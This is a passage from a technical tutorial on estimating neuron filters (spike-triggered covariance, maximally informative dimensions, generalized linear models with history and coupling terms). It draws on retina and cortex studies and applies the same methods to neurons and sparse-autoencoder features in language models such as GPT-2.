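4. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ from zero by more than chance would explain. For correlated Gaussian inputs, multiply them by C⁻¹, as in whitening.

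A cell with the filter k = (0.6, 0.8) receives two independent standard Gaussian inputs, s, and fires whenever k·s is above 1 or below −1. Among inputs that precede a spike, the variance along k is 2.525 instead of 1, while the variance at right angles to k is still 1. Subtracting the covariance matrix of all inputs from that of the inputs preceding spikes gives a matrix with rows (0.55, 0.73) and (0.73, 0.98). Multiplying this matrix by k gives 1.525k, so the filter is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.525, and the other eigenvalue is zero.

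Eigenvalues can also be negative. If the cell fires only when k·s is above 1, the inputs before a spike have a variance of only 0.20 along k, which gives an eigenvalue of −0.80. An exponential nonlinearity shifts the mean along k without changing the variance, so STC misses the filter. Samengo and Gollisch therefore recommend including the STA among the relevant directions.

STC needs Gaussian inputs, a stricter condition than the elliptical symmetry that suffices for the STA. In uncorrelated Gaussian noise, orthogonal directions are independent, so selecting inputs by k·s doesn't change their variance in directions orthogonal to k. If all inputs instead lie on a circle, a cell that fires when the horizontal coordinate is large will fire only when the vertical coordinate is small. Selecting the inputs that trigger spikes then changes the variance of the vertical coordinate, even though the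 cell's firing doesn't depend on it.

Samengo and Gollisch prove that for any spherical input distribution, conditioning on a spike changes the variance by the same amount along every irrelevant direction. In one of their simulations with non-Gaussian inputs, the variances before a spike clustered around 0.8 along these directions, where Gaussian inputs would give 1. The relevant directions still stood out from this cluster, so an experimenter can use it as the baseline if there are many more irrelevant directions than relevant ones.

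No such correction exists for an arbitrary distribution. In the "New York" example, the variance of "Manhattan" is 0.21 over all passages and 0.09 over those that activate the unit. The difference between the two covariance matrices has three nonzero eigenvalues, although one filter is enough to describe the unit.

### Several filters in one average

The STA is a single vector, so it cannot describe a unit with several filters. Suppose the unit's response to two independent standard Gaussian inputs is

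r = max(0, s₁) + max(0, s₂)

The two inputs affect the response in the same way, so the STA points along (1, 1). An LN model with this filter must give the same response to (2, −2) and (0, 0), because both have a weighted sum of zero, but the true responses are 2 and 0.

When each input is weighted by the response, STC finds the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of about −0.29 and 0.50. This is the correct number of directions, but neither eigenvector is one of the unit's filters, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs span the same plane, and STC determines only this relevant subspace. Recovering the individual filters requires an assumption about how the unit combines them.

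The eigenvectors may coincide with the filters in favourable cases. Samengo and Gollisch simulated a cell that fired most when the output of one filter was high and the output of a second was far from zero in either direction. The STA showed only the first filter, but STC recovered both from 5,000 spikes. The variance of the inputs before a spike was smallest along the first filter and largest along the second.

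MID can search for several directions at once, using histograms of their joint outputs. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek simulated a complex cell that viewed natural scenes and fired when the output of either of its two filters was far enough from zero. The best single direction captured about 60% of the information per spike, but so did many randomly chosen directions, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. Two directions fitted together captured 90%, about as much as the true pair, and the plane they spanned had an overlap of 0.82 with the true plane. Fitting too few directions omits a filter, and when inputs are correlated, the best single direction may also lie partly outside the relevant subspace and so give weight to inputs that the cell ignores.

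The histograms limit how many filters this approach can fit. With 25 bins per direction, one filter needs 25 values to describe the distribution of its output, two filters need 625, and four need 25⁴ = 390,625. By comparison, four filters over a patch of 900 pixels have only 3,600 weights. Meyer and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the nonlinearity directly by maximum likelihood, as a sum of a modest number of smooth functions.

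### Spikes that depend on earlier spikes

A cell's own activity can also distort the average. *What causes a neuron to spike?* (Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, 2003) studies the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model in which incoming current charges the cell while the charge leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and its voltage returns to zero. With the paper's settings, the effect of a current pulse decays by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 milliseconds, so the true filter is a known exponential curve.

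They drove the model with Gaussian white noise, which satisfies every condition on the inputs, but the STA still did not match the exponential. The mismatch arises because each spike resets the voltage, so current that arrived before the previous spike no longer affects it. This cuts the filter off at the time of that spike, so its length depends on the interval between spikes, and the STA averages over filters of different lengths. With STC, they found more significant eigenvectors as they collected more spikes, but none of these was the exponential either.

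To correct this, they analysed only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. This alone did not fix the average, because requiring silence excludes every stretch of noise that would have caused an earlier spike. In the covariance analysis, however, the effects of the silence spread over the whole period, while the effects of the spike were concentrated just before it. Exactly two eigenvectors were concentrated this way. One was the exponential filter, and the other reflected the requirement that the voltage cross the threshold from below.

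The method discards a large share of an active cell's spikes, and someone has to distinguish the two kinds of eigenvector. Generalized linear models avoid both problems by including past spikes as inputs.

### Ill-conditioned and scarce data

Whitening amplifies noise most with natural stimuli, whose covariance matrix can be ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest variances differ by several orders of magnitude.

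Besides ridge regression, a common remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, the directions with the largest variance, and set the filter to zero in all others. In simulations with natural images of 576 pixels, Lesica and colleagues obtained their best estimates from 75 components, which accounted for 73% of the variance. This works if the filter lies mostly in the directions that remain. If a cell responds to fine detail that varies little in the images, the truncated estimate will miss it, and the omission won't be visible in the fitted weights.

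Other remedies use knowledge about the filter. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values favours filters with few nonzero entries. Automatic locality determination assumes that the large weights are close together in space and time, and estimates their location and extent from the data. In simulations by Meyer and colleagues, structured methods like this one beat ridge regression most clearly when data were scarce. In an iterative fit, the researcher can also stop when predictions on separate data no longer improve.

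### Quadratic, gain-control and cascade models

A better estimator cannot help if the response is not an LN function of the inputs. Neuroscientists then use richer models, which differ mainly in the kinds of interaction they allow between inputs.

**Quadratic models.** These add a weight for every pair of inputs:

r = f(k·s + Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ)

The "New York" unit is a simple case because its output equals the product of the first two inputs. If the researcher adds products of inputs to the regression, least squares gives a weight of 1 to "New" × "York" and exactly zero to everything else, including "Manhattan". Linear regression is unbiased for any input distribution when the response is a linear function of the terms in the model. The individual weights of "New" and "York" also drop from 0.35 to zero, so a linear weight can only be interpreted together with the other terms in the fit.

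The quadratic model's drawback is its number of weights. For a patch of 900 pixels, it has 900 linear weights and 405,450 distinct quadratic ones. Researchers reduce this number by building Q from a few filters, which turns the quadratic model into an LN model that squares the filters' outputs and adds them.

**Gain control.** Many cells respond less to a given feature when the overall input is strong. Gain-control models express this by dividing the output of the main filter by a measure of the surrounding activity. One version that Meyer and colleagues describe is

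r = max(0, k₀·s)ᵖ / [(Σₙ wₙ (kₙ·s)²)^(p/2) + σ²]

where the filters kₙ are suppressive, the weights wₙ set their strength, and σ keeps the denominator above zero. With p = 2, σ = 3 and a single suppressive filter of weight 1, a main output of 3 gives a response of 9/9 = 1 if the suppressive filter's output is 0. If that output is 4, the response drops to 9/25 = 0.36. To fit this model, the researchers who introduced it took k₀ from the STA and the suppressive filters from the STC directions with reduced variance, and estimated the remaining parameters by maximum likelihood.

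An LN model fitted to such a cell at one stimulus strength will predict the wrong response at another, even if its filter has the right direction. The softmax in an attention head resembles gain control because it divides each term by a sum over all positions.

**Cascades.** A cascade feeds the outputs of several LN units into another LN unit:

r = f(Σₙ wₙ gₙ(kₙ·s))

The unit with two rectified inputs has this form. In models of the retina, the inner units represent the cells that converge on a ganglion cell. Researchers often require these units to share one filter shape, shifted to different places in the image, which greatly reduces the number of weights. A cascade without such constraints is an ordinary artificial neural network with one hidden layer. It can fit almost anything, given enough data, but the fitted model may be as hard to understand as the unit it was meant to explain.

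Context models multiply the weight of each input by a factor that depends on its neighbours. For instance, an auditory cell may respond less to a tone when the same tone came just before it. Meyer and colleagues note that these models are linear in each set of parameters when the others are held fixed, so researchers can fit them by alternating between ordinary regressions.

### The retina under natural scenes

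*Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) tested LN models on recordings from tiger salamander ganglion cells responding to fine-grained white noise and to natural images jittered to mimic eye movements. On both, a three-layer network predicted held-out responses substantially better than LN models and generalized linear models, and it came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability. The paper reports that the LN models failed on natural scenes, in agreement with an earlier test on the primate retina by Heitman and colleagues.

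The LN models also captured only a small part of the response to the white noise. This is more surprising, because much of their reputation comes from fitting responses to such stimuli well. McIntosh and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the noise's fine resolution. A fine pattern drives the cells that feed a ganglion cell differently, so their separate nonlinearities don't act like a single one, as they do under a coarse or uniform flicker.

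The network had about 150,000 parameters and each LN model about 4,000, yet the network predicted better after 25 minutes of training data than the LN model did after 60. The researchers describe the LN models as more prone to overfitting. The LN form is also a limit, because more data cannot fully make up for a model's inability to represent the cell. The network also outperformed the LN models when trained on one kind of stimulus and tested on the other. Generalized linear models did especially badly on this test, probably because changes in mean brightness made their exponential nonlinearity produce implausible firing rates.

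A more recent experiment supports a milder conclusion. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, fitted LN models to 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas, separately for white noise and for a natural movie with simulated eye movements. They then kept the spatial filter from one stimulus, refitted the timing and the nonlinearity on the other, and measured the loss in accuracy. The table gives the mean correlation between predicted and recorded responses for four groups of cells.

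| Cell group | White noise | Loss with the movie's spatial filter | Movie | Loss with the noise's spatial filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The LN models predicted responses to the movie about as well as responses to noise, or better, but this does not mean that the cells are closer to LN models under natural conditions. Natural movies contain large, slow changes in brightness, which are easy to predict and account for much of the variation in the response. A model's predictions can therefore correlate highly with the response and still be seriously wrong about fine detail. Averages can also hide differences between cells. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal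 Ganglion Cell Responses to Natural Images*, flashed photographs at several hundred mouse ganglion cells and found that the accuracy of LN models varied strongly from cell to cell.

The filters changed between the two stimuli. For the movie, all four groups of marmoset cells had a stronger surround, the outer region where light has the opposite effect to light in the centre. Midget cells also had a larger centre. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt their spatial processing to the stimulus.

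A cell that doesn't change could produce the same result if it is not an LN unit, because the best LN approximation to it then depends on which inputs are common. In the same way, the least-squares weight of "Manhattan" depends on how often the word accompanies "New York". *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues, 2026) identifies two nonlinear stages in the retina's outer layers that an LN model omits and that contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli. The marmoset data do not distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

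A trained language model's weights stay fixed while it processes text, so this kind of adaptation is impossible. If the filter fitted to a unit on news articles differs from the one fitted on code by more than sampling error, then either the estimator is biased for at least one of these kinds of text, or the unit's response is not an LN function of the chosen inputs.

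## Generalized linear models with response history and coupling

A generalized linear model (GLM) is an LN model in which the researcher chooses the nonlinearity and response distribution before fitting the weights by maximum likelihood. Its inputs can include anything recorded alongside the stimulus, such as the recent spikes of the cell and its neighbours. By including the cell's own spikes, a GLM can describe the reset after each spike, which distorted the integrate-and-fire neuron's STA.

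### The model and its likelihood

The GLM predicts a cell's firing rate λ at time t as

λ(t) = f(b + k·s(t) + g·h(t) + Σⱼ cⱼ·hⱼ(t))

Here s(t) is the stimulus, h(t) lists the cell's own spike counts in the bins before t, and hⱼ(t) lists those of neighbour j. The constant b sets the baseline rate. The filter k has the same role as before, g is the history filter, and each cⱼ is a coupling filter. All the weights contribute to a single sum, so this is still an LN model with more inputs.

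If f is the exponential function, each term in the sum multiplies the rate by its exponential. Suppose the baseline is 10 spikes per second. The stimulus contributes 0.69 to the sum, which doubles the rate, and a neighbour's recent spike contributes 1.10, which triples it. The cell fired 2 milliseconds ago, so the history filter contributes −3.00, which reduces the rate to a twentieth. The predicted rate is 10 × 2 × 3 × 0.05 = 3 spikes per second.

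With Poisson spike counts r(t) in bins of width Δ, the log-likelihood is

L = Σₜ [r(t) ln(λ(t)Δ) − λ(t)Δ]

apart from a constant. The first term is larger when the model predicts a high rate in bins that contain spikes. The second term subtracts the predicted count in every bin, so a model cannot score well by predicting high rates everywhere.

In *Maximum likelihood estimation of cascade point-process neural encoding models*, Paninski (2004) injected a noisy current into a cell in a slice of rat cortex and compared a plain LN model with one that also included the effects of earlier spikes. The model with history predicted the spike times much more precisely, largely because it reproduced the cell's recovery after each spike.

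### Nonlinearities that make the likelihood concave

Paninski's main result is that every local maximum of the likelihood is global if f is convex (curving upward or straight) and ln f is concave (curving downward or straight). The sum inside f is linear in the weights, so r ln f and −f are both concave in the weights. A sum of concave functions is concave, so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum it has is global.

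A simple uphill search finds the best fit from any starting point, whereas a search for maximally informative dimensions may need many restarts. If two fits to different recordings disagree, the optimizer did not cause the difference. History and coupling terms preserve the guarantee of finding the best fit because their weights enter the same sum. Products of inputs and convex penalties, such as the one in ridge regression, also preserve it.

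| f(u) | Convex? | ln f concave? | Concave Poisson likelihood guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(u) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| max(0, u) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ln(1 + exp(u)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| exp(u) below 0, 1 + u above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| u² | Yes | No | No |
| 1/(1 + exp(−u)) | No | Yes | No |

The condition rules out curves that level off and curves that respond equally to u and −u. It also rules out any f that combines several filters nonlinearly. The guarantee of a reliable optimum is of limited value if the model cannot represent the cell. Theis, Chagas and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond GLMs*, gave up the guarantee to fit a more flexible model to whisker-sensitive cells in rats. For the slowly adapting cell that benefited most, the flexible model explained 47% of the variance in the average response, compared with 15% for the linear model and 26% for a quadratic one.

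Given enough data, a GLM with the correct f recovers the filter even if the inputs are not elliptically distributed. With a wrong f, it still recovers the filter's direction if the inputs are elliptically distributed, as the STA does, but for other inputs the estimate can be biased to either side of the true direction. In simulations with inputs spread evenly over a square, a GLM with the correct f recovered the filter almost perfectly, while the STA was biased toward a corner. A GLM whose f fell to zero too quickly was biased in the opposite direction. No single f is unbiased for every cell, but for strongly asymmetric inputs Paninski recommends one that is exponential below zero and linear above it, because it limits the influence of extreme inputs.

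Many language model neurons take slightly negative values, so a Poisson rate cannot describe them. A model with a rectifier can be fitted by least squares, but the error is not convex in the filter weight k. If the only data point has input 1 and response 1, the error (1 − max(0, k))² is flat for all negative k, and gradient descent that starts there never moves. For graded responses, a researcher can instead minimize the sum of F(u) − ru over the data, where u is the filter output, r is the response, and F is a function whose slope is the nonlinearity f. This loss is convex whenever f never decreases. For a rectifier, F(u) is max(0, u)²/2.

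### Why the response distribution matters

When Meyer and colleagues simulated a cell that fired in 80% of the bins, the model that succeeded where a Poisson fit failed used a Bernoulli distribution, in which a spike has probability p and silence has probability 1 − p. Its log-likelihood is

L = Σₜ [r(t) ln p(t) + (1 − r(t)) ln(1 − p(t))]

The Bernoulli and Poisson models differ in how they score bins without a spike. Such a bin adds ln(1 − p) to the Bernoulli log-likelihood and −p to the Poisson log-likelihood. For p = 0.1 these values are nearly equal, at −0.105 and −0.1. For p = 0.99 they are −4.6 and −0.99, so the Poisson model penalizes a near-certain but wrong prediction of a spike much less than the Bernoulli model does.

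Silences are also the more informative events when the cell fires in 80% of the bins. The mean of all inputs is a weighted average of the mean before spikes and the mean before silences, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, so the mean before silences lies four times as far from the overall mean as the mean before spikes.

A saturating curve can also be used with the Bernoulli distribution. Theis and colleagues point out that the Bernoulli log-likelihood is concave when p is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−u)), although the same curve fails Paninski's condition for Poisson counts. Using the logistic function with the Bernoulli distribution gives ordinary logistic regression.

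A deterministic unit causes a different problem. If we fit a logistic curve with u = β(New + York − 1.5) to the unit that is active when both "New" and "York" have appeared, the model predicts activity with probability 0.73 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 10 when both words are present. Every further increase in β improves the fit, so the likelihood, though concave, has no finite maximum. *The problem of perfect predictors in statistical spike train models* (Farhoodi and Eden, 2021) describes the same problem in models of nerve cells, where it can arise because a cell never fires immediately after a spike. The paper's remedies include penalizing the weights and limiting the number of iterations.

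A penalty also improves the filter's direction here. Meyer and colleagues note that penalized logistic regression favours a large margin, meaning a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Each combination of "New" and "York" occurs both with and without "Manhattan", so the boundary with the largest margin ignores "Manhattan". As the penalty gets weaker, the weight on "Manhattan" becomes negligible relative to the other two. Least squares gave "Manhattan" the largest weight of the three on the same data.

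### Coupled cells in the retina

In *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008) applied the full model to 27 ganglion cells in a patch of macaque retina. The 11 ON cells respond to light getting brighter and the 16 OFF cells to light getting dimmer. The receptive fields of each type covered the patch without gaps, so the recording included every cell of these two types in that region. They showed the retina black-and-white noise at 120 frames per second, fitted the model to 7 minutes of spikes and tested it on 5 minutes of new data. They used a penalty to remove coupling filters that were not needed to fit the data.

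In one ON cell, a spike in a neighbouring ON cell briefly tripled the firing rate, and a spike in a nearby OFF cell reduced it. The coupling filters got weaker with distance. The stimulus filters had smaller surrounds than the cells' STAs, so part of the surround in an STA may come from interactions between cells rather than from light in the surround. A filter's shape can thus depend on which other terms are in the model.

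To measure what coupling adds, they refitted the model without it. Both versions predicted a cell's average response to repeated stimuli equally well, explaining 80–95% of the variance in 26 of the 27 cells. On single presentations, the coupled model gave about 8% more information per spike. It also reproduced the synchronous firing of neighbouring cells, which the uncoupled model missed. When they used each model to reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes, the coupled version recovered 20% more information.

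The gain appeared only on single presentations because the cells share noise. When a random fluctuation makes one cell fire, its neighbour is more likely to fire too, and this cannot be predicted from the stimulus alone. A language model processing fixed text has no such noise, so any gain from coupling means that the chosen inputs omit something or the function is wrong.

### Fitted models that run away

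A GLM with a fitted history filter can predict accurately one step ahead and still produce unrealistic firing rates when simulated. Gerhard, Deger and Truccolo (2017), in *On the stability and dynamics of stochastic spiking neuron models*, fitted GLMs to 99 neurons from motor areas of monkey cortex and let each model generate spikes from its own earlier output. In 35 of the 99 models, including some that had passed the usual goodness-of-fit tests, the firing rate eventually climbed to an unphysiological level, close to the limit of 500 spikes per second set by a 2-millisecond dead time after each spike.

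The cause is positive feedback. Suppose a cell has a baseline rate of 5 spikes per second, and each spike doubles its rate for the next 50 milliseconds. After one spike the rate is 10 per second, so another spike within that window is unlikely and the rate usually returns to baseline. But if five spikes fall within 50 milliseconds, the rate rises to 5 × 2⁵ = 160 per second. At that rate, the model cell fires eight spikes on average in the next 50 milliseconds, which raise the rate further.

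Gerhard and colleagues developed an approximation that predicts whether a model has a steady firing rate. In simplified form, it assumes that earlier spikes arrived at random at an average rate A. The number of spikes in the last 50 milliseconds then has a mean of 0.05A, and the expected rate in the example is 5 exp(0.05A). This equals A at about 7 and about 43 spikes per second. The rate can stay steady near 7, but above 43 it keeps growing. If each spike doubled the rate for 100 milliseconds instead of 50, the expected rate, 5 exp(0.1A), would exceed A for every A, so there would be no steady rate.

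By their full criterion, 11 of the 99 models were stable, 2 were divergent and 86 were "fragile", meaning that they had a normal steady rate that a chance burst could end. In simulations lasting 1,000 seconds, 53 of the fragile models never ran away. Replacing the exponential with a curve that grows more slowly did not prevent runaway activity in the examples they tested.

The usual tests do not detect this because the model predicts the next spike from the spikes that the real cell fired. In a simulation, the model's own errors become part of the history. A researcher can restrict the fit to stable weights, or add a penalty for differences between simulated and recorded spike trains, as *Rescuing neural spike train models from bad MLE* (2020) does. That penalty mainly reduced late self-excitation, and it lowered the likelihood less than a general penalty on large weights did.

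Pooling cells can create the same problem. In *A Population Coupling Model Identifies Reduced Propagation from V1*, Xin, Urban and colleagues (2026) found that a GLM of a whole population's combined spikes produced runaway firing rates because pooling hides each cell's pause after a spike. They added a term that lowers the predicted rate when the population has recently fired a lot.

### Coupling without a connection

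Coupling filters sometimes match actual connections between neurons. *Scalable inference of functional neural connectivity at submillisecond timescales* (2025) fitted GLMs with very fine time resolution to recordings from the rodent hippocampus, and the likely excitatory connections agreed with the known anatomy. If one neuron's spikes follow another's after a short, consistent delay, that is fairly specific evidence for a synapse, although a common source could still be driving both neurons.

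Two unconnected cells can have a large coupling weight. Suppose each cell's response is the sum of a shared input and its own independent noise, and the input and both noise terms have variance 1. Regressing one response on the other gives a weight of 0.5, because their covariance is 1 and each response has a variance of 2. More data will only make this estimate more precise. Adding the shared input to the regression reduces the coupling weight to zero, but this is possible only if the experimenter has recorded that input. Pillow and colleagues warn that their coupling filters may reflect shared input noise.

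Recording every cell does not fully solve the problem. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) summarizes work by Das and Fiete on networks with strongly correlated cells. If the fitted model has a different form from the process that generated the data, it fails to explain away some of the correlations and includes connections that do not exist. "Manhattan" got its weight this way, even though the regression also included both words that the unit reads. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), collecting more data does not remove the bias. Recording just after a simple input has suppressed the network, while it is far from its usual balance, could reduce the bias.

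Stimulating one cell and recording the others is a more direct test, but the common tools are imprecise. Optogenetics makes neurons sensitive to light, and a broad flash activates many at once. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber et al., 2023) simulates three neurons, A, B and C, where light activates A and B but only B drives C. A standard cross-correlation analysis wrongly indicated that A also drives C, because A and B fired together.

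Their correction uses the short period after a spike when a cell cannot fire again. Whether a flash arrives during this period is nearly random, so it works like random assignment in a trial. Suppose B responds to 60% of flashes when it is ready to fire and to none when it has just fired, while C fires after 30% of flashes when B is ready and 12% when B has just fired. The estimated effect of a spike in B on C is then (0.30 − 0.12)/(0.60 − 0) = 0.3. Comparing flashes when A is ready with flashes when A has just fired should show no difference in C. The researchers also subtract differences in C's activity before the flash, since a cell that has just fired may be in a more active network. In their simulations, this method separated connected from unconnected pairs where the standard analysis failed.

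### History and coupling in a transformer

A researcher could fit the same equation to a neuron in a language model, with token positions in place of time bins. The history filter would then weight the neuron's activations at earlier positions. In a standard transformer, however, those activations cannot affect its activations at later positions within a forward pass (a single run of the model over a text).

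At position t − 1, a neuron in the feed-forward block of layer 10 adds its output to the residual stream after that layer's attention heads have read the stream. The first heads that can carry this output to position t are in layer 11, so they cannot deliver it to the same neuron in layer 10. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe the general pattern, in which information reaches a block only from lower layers, at the same position or earlier ones.

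The neuron's activations may still predict each other. Suppose its activation is the sum of a part that depends on the topic and stays constant through a passage, and an independent part that changes with each word, both with variance 1. The regression weight on the previous activation is 0.5, as for the two unconnected cells, and the history term alone explains a quarter of the variance. But if the researcher sets the activation at t − 1 to zero and reruns the model on the same text, the activation at t does not change.

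The history term is a proxy for the topic. Its weight drops to zero if the topic is among the inputs, and history adds no information if the input is the neuron's full weighted sum. An improvement in R² from a history term can therefore show that the chosen inputs lack some relevant context. Using a history term is risky when the description replaces the neuron inside the running model, because the history would then consist of the description's own predictions, as in a runaway simulation.

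GLMs also usually assume fixed filters. *Time-varying generalized linear models* (Weng, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reviews extensions for higher visual areas, where a neuron's sensitivity can change within milliseconds. A language model's weights do not change as it reads, but a history term may also pick up changes in the statistics of the text.

When a model generates text, a neuron can affect its own later activations, because it can influence which token the model produces, and that token becomes the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. If the researcher replays the same tokens instead, changing the neuron at one position again has no effect on it at the next.

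The lack of a path from later layers back to earlier ones can cause a model to fail at questions that require two steps. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, which found that a model sometimes works out the first step too deep in the network for the remaining layers to complete the second. Copying the vector from the later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of these failures.

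Some architectures do have recurrence. State-space models pass information from one position to the next within a layer, and Tirosh and colleagues train a transformer that feeds its predicted next-token distribution back in as input with each new token. In a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, a neuron's output in one loop can reach the same neuron at a later position in the next loop. A history term could describe a causal effect in any of these models.

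In a standard transformer, the layers and positions of the two units in a coupling term determine whether a path exists between them. The table lists the possible sources for a feed-forward neuron in layer 10 at position t.

| Source | Path to the neuron within a forward pass |
|---|---|
| The same neuron at t − 1 | None |
| Another feed-forward neuron in layer 10, at any position | None |
| A feed-forward neuron in layer 5 at t | Through the residual stream |
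| A feed-forward neuron in layer 5 at t − 1 | Through an attention head in layers 6 to 10 |
| A feed-forward neuron in layer 15 at t − 1 | None |

If no path connects two components, such as attention heads in the same layer, a coupling weight between them can only reflect shared input or a wrong function in the fitted model. Even when a path makes a causal effect possible, the weight may be mostly due to shared input.

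An intervention can settle this much more easily in a language model than in the brain. The researcher changes the activation of one layer 5 neuron, reruns the model on the same text and records the change in the layer 10 neuron. The two runs differ only in this intervention, so the recorded change is its exact effect on that text, including indirect effects through the layers in between. To isolate the direct effect at the same position, the researcher can hold the outputs of those layers at their original values. Apart from the rescaling of the residual stream, the direct effect on the layer 10 neuron's weighted sum is the change in the layer 5 neuron's activation times w·o, where o is the layer 5 neuron's output vector and w is the layer 10 neuron's weight vector.

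## Choosing the inputs when the component belongs to a language model

A plain neuron is already an LN function of its input vector x, and its filter w is stored in the model's weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives this form for GPT-2's neurons. A standard sparse autoencoder feature is also an LN function of x. But some autoencoders keep only the k largest feature activations at each position, so a single filter no longer describes a feature exactly, because its activity also depends on the other features.

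Fitting an LN model to recorded pairs of x and activation can at best recover w, and least squares may fail to do so because real stream vectors need not be elliptically distributed. The fit is still a good way to test an estimator, because a researcher can check its results against the true filters in the weight file before trusting it elsewhere. Neuroscientists usually need simulated cells for this.

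Knowing w does not explain the neuron, though. In the smallest GPT-2, w is a list of 768 unlabelled numbers, and x is what the earlier layers computed from the text. A fitted model can help explain the neuron if its inputs come from earlier in the computation or are easier for a person to read.

### Words, earlier features and named properties

One option is to use the text itself. The input has an entry for every combination of token and position, equal to 1 if that token occurs at that position and 0 otherwise. A weight of 0.8 on "guitar" three positions back means that the word adds 0.8 to the weighted sum when it occurs there, whatever the other words are. A reader can interpret such a filter immediately, but it has very many weights and must approximate all the layers between the text and the component with one weighted sum.

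Neurons or sparse features in earlier layers are closer to the component, so a single weighted sum of them is more likely to fit. But readers can learn little from a large weight on an earlier feature until someone has explained that feature, and a wrong label makes the whole filter misleading. The language model's own weights already give an earlier neuron's direct effect, so a fit is mainly useful for total effects, which include the paths through the layers in between.

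*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) comes close to such a fit. For a random sample of features from an autoencoder with about a million features, it measures each feature's correlation with every neuron in all preceding layers. These correlations show whether a feature copies a single neuron, but they can miss an accurate filter that combines many neurons. If a feature is the sum of 100 independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, yet a regression on all 100 explains it completely.

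When the inputs are named properties, the researcher lists properties such as "in French", "about music" or "inside a quotation" and scores every passage for each one. The filter is short, and each weight is easy to interpret. However, the scoring requires human annotators or another model, and errors in the scores distort the weights. The fit also cannot reveal a property missing from the list. If a neuron responds to legal language and the list includes "formal" but not "legal", the regression will give "formal" a positive weight.

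### How many weights a filter over words needs

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A filter that covers the current position and the 63 before it has 64 × 50,257 = 3,216,448 weights, about 280 times as many as the filter for Chichilnisky's colour display.

The structure of the model suggests a way to reduce this number. As *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes, GPT-2 forms its first residual stream vector by adding a vector for the token, its embedding, to a vector for the position. If the component depends linearly on the embeddings, the weight of token v at distance j is

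k(j, v) = e(v)·q(j)

where e(v) is the token's embedding, which is known, and q(j) is a list of 768 numbers to be fitted. The filter then has 64 × 768 = 49,152 free weights. Words with similar embeddings automatically get similar weights, so data on common words also help to estimate the weights of rare ones. The assumption fails if a deep component treats two words with similar embeddings very differently.

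*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) offers some support for this shortcut in the first layer. It reports that for more than 80% of that layer's neurons, the input weights have a similarity of at least 0.5 to a simple sum of word embeddings, counting some matches that involve attention heads. The similarity alone is weak evidence, because adding up the best 100 of 50,257 random vectors with 768 entries would already give a similarity of about 0.75 to any target. The words chosen for one neuron, with a similarity of 0.69, are more convincing because they are mostly first names, such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Rebecca".

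For the current token, a researcher can use the component's own weights as q(0) instead of fitting it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this for sparse features, multiplying each feature's encoder weights by the token embeddings to find the tokens that tend to activate it. This method ignores any changes to the embedding made by the layers before the feature.

Another way to shorten the filter is to separate the word from its position:

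k(j, v) = p(j) c(v)

Each word has one strength c(v), and all words share one profile p(j) that describes how the effect changes with distance. If "guitar" has a strength of 2 and the profile halves with each step back from 1 at the current position, the word contributes 2 at the current position, 1 at the previous one and 0.5 at the one before that. This takes 64 + 50,257 = 50,321 weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) derives filters of this form from GPT-2's weights for some first-layer neurons. The form suits a neuron that responds to the general topic but not one that depends on word order. A filter for "New York" needs weight on "New" one position back and on "York" at the current position, but none on the reverse order, which no product p(j) c(v) can provide.

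The two shortcuts can also be combined, with c(v) = e(v)·q. The table shows how many active responses each form would need for an error of about 6 degrees, calculated with Paninski's formula for the threshold cell from the earlier example. The formula assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and an unconstrained filter, so the counts are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Form of the filter | Weights | Active responses needed |
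|---|---|---|
| One weight per token and position | 3,216,448 | 126 million |
| Word and position separated | 50,321 | 2 million |
| Through embeddings | 49,152 | 1.9 million |
| Both shortcuts | 832 | 33,000 |

If the filter covers only the current token, exactly one entry of the input is 1 at any time, so the least-squares weight for a token is the component's mean activation on it, apart from a constant that all tokens share. *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) uses such means for 12,800 neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. It keeps only the 100 tokens with the highest mean for each neuron, which discards any tokens that suppress the neuron.

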